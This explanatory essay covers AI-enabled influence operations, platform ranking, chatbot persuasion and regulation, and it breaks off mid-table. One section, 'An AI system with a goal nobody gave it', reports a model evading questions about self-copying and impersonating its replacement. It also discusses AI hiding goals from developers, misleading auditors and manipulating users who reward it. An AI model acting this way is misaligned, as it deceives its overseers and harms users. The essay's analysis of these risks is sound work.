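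Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) recounts a Bloomberg investigation into a network that used fake activity to inflate its view counts. Some videos gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour, but then the counts stopped moving, and the posts got almost no likes or reposts. Even the reach of such networks is therefore uncertain, because investigators often have to rely on public view counts that propagandists can manipulate.

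Another Russian operation, Storm-1516, had more success with one story. On 20 October, a new X account with few followers posted fake videos accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Fifteen suspected bots shared them at once, and three accounts with large followings did so about 12 hours later. One video had roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The bots were only a small part of the operation, which depended on established accounts to reach an audience.

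The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools also repeated falsehoods from the video. Someone who would distrust an unknown account might believe the same claim from a chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which propagandists fill websites with false stories so that future AI models learn from them. A pro-Russian network called Pravda appears to be doing this already, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

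China's long-running Spamouflage network posed as American voters on X and questioned whether US elections were fair. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that it had "no chance" of swaying a real political conversation. He considers it more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad who criticise Beijing (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

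Some of the largest audiences went to a business that hired real people. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes its "ghost creators", paid actors who read AI-written scripts in nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The videos reached millions of viewers. Like networks of AI-run accounts, they give the impression that many people are independently saying the same thing, but the coordination is harder to spot because the people on screen are real.

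The investigators did not measure whether any of these campaigns changed votes or opinions. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, adding that propaganda can still reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, thinks posts in the final days of an election campaign are meant more to make people angry or afraid, and so affect who votes.

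### Simulated swarms

Researchers can't ethically release a political swarm on a real platform, so some build artificial platforms. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which LLMs control both the ordinary users and the propagandists. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, had also worked on the *Science* article.

In the main tests, 1,000 propagandist accounts tried to influence 10,000 simulated users. The researchers ran each test 13 times and compared it with runs that had no propagandists. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. About half the users interacted with a propagandist but rarely passed the messages on.

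An LLM judged how persuasive each post was and which way it pointed, and a fixed rule then changed the user's belief:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Olejnik and colleagues chose the rule that sets how far each post moves a simulated user, and doubling the update rate would have doubled that movement. Real people may ignore a message, laugh at it or turn against the sender, and nobody has checked the simulated reactions against theirs. The results were statistically significant, which shows only that the simulator produced consistent results over repeated runs. A further run with 100,000 users and 10,000 propagandists tested whether the software could handle that many accounts, not whether a bigger swarm persuades more people. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world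 persuasion. The simulator is more useful for tracing how a campaign's posts reach people and for testing defences.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) examined whether coordinated accounts could get a recommender to show chosen items to other users. It measured reach, which is easier to simulate than belief, using 200 simulated accounts and real data on news, films and music. When the recommender picked items at random, coordination had almost no effect. When it ranked items by popularity, coordination raised the chosen items' share of other users' recommendations by 47 percentage points in the music test and 14 in the film test.

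A more sophisticated film recommender was much harder to exploit. Fake profiles had essentially no effect at rates up to 15%, and at 25% the chosen films gained only about 3.5 percentage points. A network would struggle to reach that share of a whole platform, but it might in a small community. X's feed doesn't simply rank posts by popularity either, but fake likes could still distort the data its model learns from. Li and colleagues note that showing people an item does not prove that it persuades them.

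### Finding the coordination

Platforms can find copied messages by searching for identical text, but this no longer works well when an LLM can word the same claim in many ways. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, argues that investigators should look for signs that accounts are connected, such as similar timing, shared targets, reused websites and the same story moving between platforms.

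The basic way to detect a network of AI-run accounts is to look for similarities that independent people would be unlikely to produce. Suppose two accounts each share 10 articles from a pool of 1,000. If they chose at random, they would have 0.1 articles in common on average (10 × 10 ÷ 1,000). An overlap of eight would be suspicious, and a group of fifty accounts with the same overlap would be far more so. But people don't choose at random. Readers of the same newspaper share the same articles, and members of a real protest group post at the same time because they have agreed to.

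False alarms also become a serious problem on a large platform. If 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones. If the platform suspended every flagged account, about 92% of the suspended accounts would belong to real people. Scala therefore recommends judging the strength of the evidence separately from the seriousness of the harm. Weak evidence of a serious threat might justify closer monitoring but not a public accusation.

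AI makes networks of fake accounts harder to detect because the accounts can differ in their habits as well as their wording. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. They also point out that platforms have mixed incentives, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising. In the United States, cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies weakened before the midterms, according to sources quoted in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

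AI companies have useful evidence of their own because they can see what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to the fake think tank behind them. If an operator downloads an open model and runs it privately, investigators lose this evidence and can only study the accounts' public behaviour.

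## Whether an AI system could move a whole population

An AI swarm relies on a ranking algorithm that someone else controls to show people its posts. The company that owns the algorithm can directly change what people see, and a chatbot company can change what its model tells every user by editing one set of instructions. An AI system might also start pushing people towards something that neither its developer nor its users asked for. These cases require different kinds of access, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

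### A platform owner who changes the ranking

A platform's owner already has all the access it needs. It can change the weights in the ranking formula, hide posts, choose when to send notifications and, if it runs a chatbot, rewrite the chatbot's instructions. But it also needs staff who will go along with the plan, and users who don't notice or don't mind.

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. One edit affected conversations with users everywhere, but it was so clumsy that people spotted it almost immediately.

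Experiments give some idea of what a subtler owner could do. Moving hostile posts up or down on X changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two degrees, and switching X's algorithm on shifted some users' opinions on current issues. Hidden persuasion by a chatbot did much less. In the eight-week test by Velez and colleagues, seven weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up, with every estimate within 0.03 SD of zero. This is evidence against an owner being able to win people over by patient repetition, but the test involved too little repetition to show much about what dozens of conversations would do. On average, users the chatbot tried to persuade in favour of basic income had only three conversations that mentioned it, and those it tried to persuade against it had fewer than two.

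Hidden influence may work better when people are already dealing with the subject. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with an AI assistant that made slanted suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant.

No one has shown that an owner could decide an election by combining these methods across a country for months, and no experiment has changed everybody's feed at once. Velez and colleagues argue that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. This is a good argument about chatbots, but it applies less well to feeds, where an owner can persuade by choosing which of other people's posts to show, and users can't easily tell when the choice is political.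 LLMs can also read and sort every post cheaply, so an owner, or a government putting pressure on one, could bury an opinion without employing thousands of censors.

### An outsider who has to find an audience

An outsider can run a persuasive chatbot for a few cents per conversation, but getting people to talk to it is harder. Most persuasion experiments skip this step by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difficulty in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI about a political issue. They spent $199.74 on advertisements and got 55 conversations. Offering people $1 to take part worked better, but only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw that advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

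The researchers then estimated that if the advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, and would cost about $4 million at the prices they had paid. They counted as a "vote" each person who, because of the conversation, would still support a policy on college fees a month later. The estimate assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants. Choices between well-known candidates are probably harder to change than opinions on such a policy.

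Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on a cautious assumption about how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose answers ranged from 1% to 60% with a median of 14%, and used the lowest. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

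Newer models are more persuasive than campaign videos once a conversation begins, but stronger arguments don't reach people who scroll past the invitation to chat. AI-run accounts avoid this problem by joining conversations people are already having, but nobody has measured how many opinions they could change.

An outsider might do better by taking over an audience that somebody else has built. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of AI models, raise the possibility that malicious actors could gain control of models that people rely on for political information. The models might seldom refuse to help, since all four in the first experiment argued for the assigned side in every conversation. The outsider would then have the same power as the company that owns the model, at least until the company noticed.

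### An AI system with a goal nobody gave it

Some AI systems already reach huge audiences and may have an incentive to change them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that systems can persuade people even if nobody designed them to. In simulations, recommenders and chatbots have learned to influence users in ways that increased the systems' reward. Bengio and colleagues warn that current training methods may reward models for manipulating people.

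A system like this would push each person in whatever direction increased its reward, without any plan for society as a whole. That might mean angrier politics for one user and more gambling videos for another. The population would become more polarised only if polarised people brought in more reward, and nobody has shown that a live feed has learned to exploit this.

A different possibility is that an AI agent with long-term plans sets out to turn voters against, for example, a law restricting AI. It would have to reach many people, stick to its aim across thousands of conversations and hide that aim from its developer. A model inside a popular chatbot would already have the audience. If training had given the model a political slant, every copy would share it, so the copies wouldn't need to coordinate as a swarm does. But millions of slanted conversations would also leave a lot of evidence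 for the developer to find.

Many of the alarming examples involve models following instructions. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model, gave evasive answers about having copied itself to another server and then pretended to be the model meant to replace it. Researchers had told it to defend its goal at all costs. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote coercive arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS, but only after researchers asked it to persuade someone to join. These tests show that models can deceive and will sometimes make dangerous arguments. They don't show a model choosing a political aim and manipulating the public to achieve it, and nobody has documented a case of that.

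An AI system with its own goal might not need to influence the public. Misleading a dozen engineers would be much easier than persuading ten million voters, and it could help the system more. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a system could try to persuade the people responsible for auditing it. In an experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, 108 people spent half an hour on tasks involving 40,000-word documents, and AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes influence over people as a step in other threats, such as copying a model's weights out of the company.

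### A close election in numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on reach:

people changed = population × share reached × effect per person × share persisting

Suppose 5 million people vote in a state and one candidate leads by 25,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so 12,500 switches would produce a tie. The inputs in this table are illustrative, and "effect per person" means the increase in the chance that someone switches.

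| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share reached | 1% | 40% |
| Effect per person reached | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Share persisting until the vote | 15% | 40% |
| **Voters who switch** | **150** | **40,000** |

The low figure for reach is close to the response the paid chatbot advertisement got. The high figure would require an extremely popular app. McQue reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, but they are spread across several companies. The persistence figures are close to the share of chatbots' effects that remained after ten months and after one month. The figures for the effect per person are the least certain, because most experiments measure opinions on a scale rather than votes.

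The high result is more than 260 times the low one. Reach accounts for a factor of 40, far more than persuasiveness or persistence.

The covert chatbot experiment gives a more realistic effect for an owner who wants to stay hidden. It estimated a shift of 1 percentage point in support for basic income, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. This estimate already includes some fading, because the final survey came at the end of the eight weeks. If the same shift applied to votes and the chatbot reached 40% of voters, 20,000 people would switch, enough to change the result. But people have much firmer opinions about candidates than about basic income, and if the effect were a tenth as large, only 2,000 would switch. An experiment would need almost 80,000 people to detect a one-point difference reliably with a simple poll before the vote, so an effect too small to detect in a study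 of 2,600 could still matter in a close election.

The opposing campaign can use the same tools. If it were three quarters as effective as the campaign in the high case, it would win back 30,000 of the 40,000 voters, and the leader would still win. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such contests could come to depend on who has the most capable AI. An owner who secretly favoured one side would have a further advantage, because the other side couldn't change the ranking in response.

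If the high campaign ran ten months before the election and only 15% of its effect remained by election day, it would change 15,000 votes, barely enough to win.

Adding up the audiences of several channels also exaggerates the total. If advertisements, a chatbot and AI-run accounts each reached 20% of voters independently, together they would reach 49%, not 60%. The real figure would probably be lower, since heavy users of one app often use the others too. A second message to the same person is likely to add less than the first, and many of the people reached will already support the candidate.

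Repeated testing could increase the effect. Suppose a campaign writes 100 messages whose true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it could always identify the best message, that message's effect would average about 3.3 points. Real tests are noisy, so some messages win by luck. If that noise were as large as the real differences between messages, the winner's true effect would average about 2.9 points. A platform owner could repeat this process on millions of users, but it can't see how anyone votes. It would have to test for clicks, posts or survey answers, and the messages that do best on those may not win the most votes.

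### How easily people change their minds

The main reason to doubt that an AI system could move a whole population is a long line of research finding that campaigns and the media change few minds directly. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. It also cites a 2020 trial in which anti-Trump advertisements had little effect, even though targeted voters saw an average of 754 of them.

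Simon and Altay argue that people are naturally wary, especially of sources they don't know. In studies from 40 countries with more than 194,000 participants, people were good at spotting false news and were more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, add that people mostly find misinformation because they want it, and that plenty of it is already available. Most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. For misinformation to outweigh reliable news, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

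People who worry about AI persuasion can accept most of this, because a chatbot that someone uses every day isn't an unknown source. Friends and partners influence people far more than advertisements do, partly because people spend so much time with them and have come to trust them. A chatbot that gives someone good advice about recipes and tax forms for a year may honestly earn some of that trust, and its owner could then use that trust to influence the person's politics. Persuasiveness is also easier to train than accuracy on difficult questions, because a company can ask users whether they changed their minds but needs experts to check whether the new view is correct.

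In 2023, *Misinformation reloaded?* called it "entirely speculative" that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that companion apps have tens of millions of users, so the relationships now exist, but it is still speculative that chatbots would use them to spread misinformation.

The sceptics also have evidence about familiar chatbots. Velez and colleagues gave people four weeks to get used to a chatbot before the hidden persuasion began. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in that time, but the persuasion still had little effect. Four weeks of paid tasks may not create the attachment that some people have to a companion chatbot, though, and no experiment has tested political persuasion after years of use.

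Simon and Altay expect people to dismiss chatbots that seem biased, much as many conspiracy theorists dismiss Wikipedia. They also suggest that LLMs persuade best when their claims are true. Later experiments weakened the second argument, because models told to promote conspiracy theories were often about as persuasive as when they debunked them.

Bengio and colleagues leave the question open. They note that people have more to lose by being wrong in real life than in an experiment, and that competing views may limit the influence of any one source. But they think the risk could rise sharply as companies train more persuasive models and people come to depend on them more.

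The sceptics have the better case on outsiders trying to change votes in a national election, where most people already know the parties and hear from both sides. Their evidence is less reassuring about platform owners, because the field experiments tested messages competing for attention, not control over which messages people see. The experiments are also weaker evidence about local referendums and party primaries, where voters have fewer firm opinions and no party label to guide them.

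### Polarisation

Rival campaigns can cancel each other out in an election and still make people more polarised, because each side's attacks can make its own supporters dislike the other party more. Someone who only wants to divide a country can therefore promote both sides' attacks without having to persuade anyone to switch.

A platform owner could probably increase hostility modestly. If an owner showed everyone a few more hostile posts a day, and the 2.5-degree drop in warmth towards the other party measured on X lasted, the effect would equal about four years of the recent rise in American polarisation. Nobody has shown that it would last, and six months of altered rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence.

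Effects on a whole population could be larger, because politicians and users would adapt to the new ranking, or smaller, because people might get used to the hostile posts or leave. An outsider would struggle to have the same effect without an equally large audience. The evidence doesn't suggest that any of the three could quickly turn a fairly calm country into a violently divided one.

### Self-harm

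An election depends on the total number of votes, so an effect that fades or that an opponent cancels may not matter. An injury remains even if the person's mood later recovers, and helping one teenager doesn't undo the harm to another. The calculation therefore has to count additional cases:

excess cases = people exposed × base rate × (relative risk − 1)

The base rate is the share of people who would come to harm without the exposure. Relative risk is the chance of harm with the exposure divided by the chance without it, so 1 means no effect and 2 means twice the risk.

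Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 million young people use an app, and 2 in every 1,000 would need hospital treatment for self-harm in a given year anyway. If the app's feed raised that risk by 1%, there would be 200 extra cases; if it raised the risk by 25%, there would be 5,000. If the feed protected people, the relative risk would be below 1, and the result would be the number of cases prevented.

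All 5,000 extra cases could come from a small group. Suppose 1% of the users have a base rate of 5% and the feed doubles their risk, but it has no effect on anyone else:

100,000 × 5% × (2 − 1) = 5,000

If the feed also worsened this group's mood by half a standard deviation (SD), average mood across all users would fall by only 0.005 SD. That is a twelfth of the improvement people reported after leaving Facebook, and even an experiment on tens of thousands of people would probably miss it.

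A study of a few thousand people would be too small to detect the difference reliably, even if it counted cases directly. With 5,000 people using the feed and 5,000 not using it, researchers would expect about 12 or 13 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, a gap small enough that it often arises by chance. They would need to follow roughly 280,000 people for a year to detect it reliably.

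Nobody knows the true relative risk for a ranked feed or a chatbot. It could be close to 1 if people see distressing posts mainly because they are already unwell. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* notes reported cases of suicide linked to AI influence but calls the understanding of cause and effect "still quite immature".

Serious harm to a small number of people is more plausible than a general rise in self-harm across the population, and nobody has to intend it. A platform owner could cause it by ranking posts for viewing time and ignoring what happens to the few users who get the most distressing ones. An outsider could seek out vulnerable people one at a time and wouldn't need a large audience. A chatbot trained to win users' approval could learn to harm only the few who reward it for doing so, as one did in a simulation.

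## What platforms, governments and users can do

A platform can change how it ranks posts without waiting for a law, as Facebook did when it stopped counting angry reactions. Governments have mostly regulated other things, such as who may open an account, how long an app can hold a teenager's attention and what a chatbot must disclose. Many of these measures are less than two years old, so there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

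### Changing what the ranker rewards

Platforms could rank posts mainly by what people say they want. YouTube already predicts this from survey answers and uses it alongside watch time. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, this kind of re-ranking reduced anger and hostility, but it would also have shown people fewer posts from the other political side.

Ranking by cross-party approval is meant to avoid that side effect. X uses the idea for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. Its software models a volunteer's rating of a note roughly like this:

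rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software estimates every term from the ratings. If only left-leaning volunteers like a note, the last term accounts for their approval and the note's helpfulness stays low. X shows a note publicly only if its helpfulness passes a threshold, which normally requires approval from people who usually disagree. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that adding a note to a post cut further reposts by nearly half. But most proposed notes never pass the threshold, and others appear after the post has spread.

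Stray and colleagues applied related ideas to whole feeds and found a small drop in polarisation, with mixed effects on how long people spent on each platform. The main objection to cross-party ranking is that it favours whatever both sides already accept, so a post supporting civil rights would probably have scored badly in Alabama in 1960.

### Letting users choose the feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed meets the requirement. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier for Dutch users to find, and to stop its apps from switching people back to the profiled feed.

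Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that any user can select. This gives people more control, but most keep the default feed. The evidence for chronological feeds is weak, since switching to one didn't measurably change polarisation on Facebook or opinions on X.

### The EU's case against addictive design

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so. In 2026 it used these duties to challenge the design of feeds directly:

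| Date | Platform | Preliminary finding | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features encourage compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender less focused on engagement |
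| 6 November | TikTok | The feed draws users into "rabbit holes" about sadness, isolation or body image | Rank by what users say they want, not by signals such as viewing time |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. It also says that TikTok's screen-time tools are easy to dismiss. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that Meta's tools are easy to dismiss too, including those on by default for teenagers.

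The November case is the most relevant to ranking. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

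All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case "contestable". The evidence is also limited, because tests of a feed can show that it repeats distressing videos but not how many people those videos harm.

TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, its records could help show whether the changes protected people.

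The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risk, and a detailed procedure for these requests took effect in October 2025. Access to public data has been a separate dispute. That same month, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on researchers' access, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Wider access could improve much of the evidence on feeds, but more people would handle sensitive records, so the rules require researchers to protect that data.

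### Age limits

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep them out, but children and parents face no penalty. In an early evaluation, researchers working for the Australian government found that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 could still access accounts on major platforms, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. In September 2026, Australia's parliament doubled the maximum fine for platforms to A$99 million.

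The 61% figure measures compliance, not well-being. A rule that some children evade might still help if enough friends leave social media together. But those who evade it may include the most compulsive users. Children who stay on may also hide problems from their parents because they aren't supposed to be on the app.

The UK isn't waiting for the answer and plans its own under-16 rule from spring 2027, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. France also proposed an under-15 ban, but in July 2026 the Commission told it that the ban conflicted with the DSA, because only the EU can require platforms to enforce an age limit (Tech Policy Press' *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children*).

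In September the European Commission proposed an EU-wide law, the KIDS Act. Children under 13 would not be allowed accounts. Those aged 13 to 15 could have only "mini accounts" linked to a parent's account, with limited contacts and an hour of screen time a day. For everyone under 18, the proposal would ban infinite scroll without stopping points, notifications during sleeping hours and profiling-based feeds that lead to harmful rabbit holes. AI chatbots would be off by default. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the law.

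The design rules could protect children who get past the age check if the platform knows or suspects they are young. The age check also burdens adults, because platforms can't identify children without checking everyone. Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Smalley that adults would need identity documents and smartphones to open accounts. The Commission says its age-verification app stores no identity documents or biometric data, but CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objects that the proposal leaves important technical and security standards to be decided later.

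Age limits also do nothing to protect vulnerable adults. Parker argues in *Online harms* that governments should regulate online spaces for everyone, not only the young. A separate EU law, the planned Digital Fairness Act, may do more to achieve this. In May 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the act would target addictive design and set strict limits on AI in social media, Malay Mail reports. The Commission planned to propose it towards the end of the year.

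### The American trials

The United States has relied more on lawsuits. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have argued that the design of the apps caused the harm. In 2026 juries accepted this argument in two important cases.

In Los Angeles, a woman known as KGM testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded her $6 million, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). It was a test case for many similar claims. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). A verdict in one person's case doesn't settle the scientific dispute about how social media affects teenagers in general.

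In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations and set penalties of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, show warnings, restrict AI chatbots and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. The limit would affect only heavy users, because it allows about three hours a day, slightly more than the typical social media user worldwide spends on all platforms combined. Meta disputes the verdict.

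Later in August, Meta settled with most US states during a federal trial in Oakland, California. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum averages $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the changes to its apps may matter more than the money.

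Those changes include daily time limits for teenagers and a block on overnight use that only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The Illinois Attorney General's Office adds that Meta will stop sending teenagers notifications during school hours, hide "like" counts from them and block their access to beauty filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. For five years, an independent auditor will check whether the changes work.

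The settlement still needs court approval. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak.

Meta will tighten its daily limits further only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures, according to News From The States. This condition protects Meta's business, but it also addresses the risk that restricting one platform could just send teenagers to another. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram spent the time they saved on other apps. A block that only a parent can lift should work better than the voluntary limits that most students exceeded in earlier trials, although no trial has tested it.

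### Political advertisements and chatbots

Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to carry a label showing who paid for them and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as religion or ethnicity. Because tailoring a message adds little to its effect, the limits on targeting probably prevent little persuasion. The labels may be more useful, since they let journalists and opponents see and answer a campaign's claims.

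Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That removed a cheap way for new parties to reach voters, but the platforms' ranking algorithms can still spread unpaid posts.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, covers manipulation more directly. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

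The last condition excludes many cases. A betting app that used AI to target people just after heavy losses might meet it, because the financial harm could be serious. A chatbot that secretly shifted millions of people's views on tax policy slightly probably would not, even if the combined effect changed a law. A lower threshold would cover more of these cases, but might also cover ordinary advertising and campaigning.

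California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will respond well after hundreds of messages, when safeguards are least reliable, and teenagers can easily dismiss the reminders.

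China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, banned emotional manipulation and required a person to take over when a user expressed suicidal intent. Human help could save lives, but it requires companies to monitor very private conversations in a country where the state already censors chatbots.

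Developers also test their own models for manipulation. Google DeepMind measures harmful manipulation in experiments with people, and OpenAI's MakeMePay test has a model try to talk its conversation partner into handing over money. Such tests can reveal a problem before release, but companies choose the tests and decide what to do about the results. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks it tracks under its safety framework, saying it would handle it through other policies. Average results can also hide the worst behaviour, as in the simulation where a model manipulated only the 2% of users who rewarded it.

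### Proving who is behind an account

A platform could make AI swarms more expensive by requiring proof of personhood, evidence that each account belongs to a different human being. This need not reveal the person's name:

1. The user shows an identity document or a biometric scan to an issuer once.
2. The issuer signs a digital token created on the user's phone, without seeing the token itself.
3. The platform checks the signature and makes sure that no other account has used the token, but doesn't learn who the user is.

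Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger identity signals of this kind but warn that they are "no panacea". Millions of people lack identification, biometric scans threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Operators can also rent real people's identities. The paid actors who read AI-written scripts before the US midterms would have passed any identity check.

Requiring real names on platforms could severely harm free speech. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be safe only while they are anonymous, and a leaked database would expose them all at once. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms verify people but let them post anonymously, repeat the checks periodically and charge small fees. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which might deter a petty fraudster but not a government.

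Provenance marks apply to the content instead of the account. A camera or AI program attaches a signed record of how it made a picture or video, and other software can check whether anyone has altered the record. But a screenshot usually removes the record, and a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. Text is even harder to mark because people can copy or reword it. Studies reviewed in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't reliably reduce their influence.

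Schroeder and colleagues also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-profit groups and international institutions that would share evidence of coordinated campaigns and publish verified reports. It would look for coordination and leave others to judge what is true. Regulators could use its reports to impose penalties, and advertisers could refuse to fund platforms that ignored the problem. The observatory would depend on platforms sharing data, and it could silence a real protest movement by wrongly accusing it. Governments may not want to help, since domestic politicians are often among the main sources of misleading information.

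### Training people to resist

Fan and colleagues tested a short online lesson in which people play the part of an LLM in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. They also learn how a model can become biased or persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this lesson or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason or recommended a hotel.

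The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the lesson. If the chatbot would have persuaded half of the participants without the lesson, it would persuade about 37% of them with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 66% lower odds, so the true benefit could be tiny. People also became less likely to agree to the honest request for charity, which suggests general caution more than an ability to spot manipulation. In the hotel test, people who had taken the lesson rated the chatbot as more ethical, although it was promoting "featured" hotels. The study tested people immediately after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

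Users can take some simpler steps. Delivering notifications in batches reduced stress in one trial, and using a phone for an hour less each day improved mood in another. People can also check a chatbot's political claims elsewhere before acting on them. But they can't easily notice when a ranking algorithm leaves posts out of their feed, and someone in a crisis is less able to manage what they see.

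### What would bind a platform's owner

An owner who wants to manipulate people can weaken any safeguard that the platform runs itself. The measures therefore differ in how much they would constrain one:

| Measure | Effect on an owner who wants to manipulate users |
|---|---|
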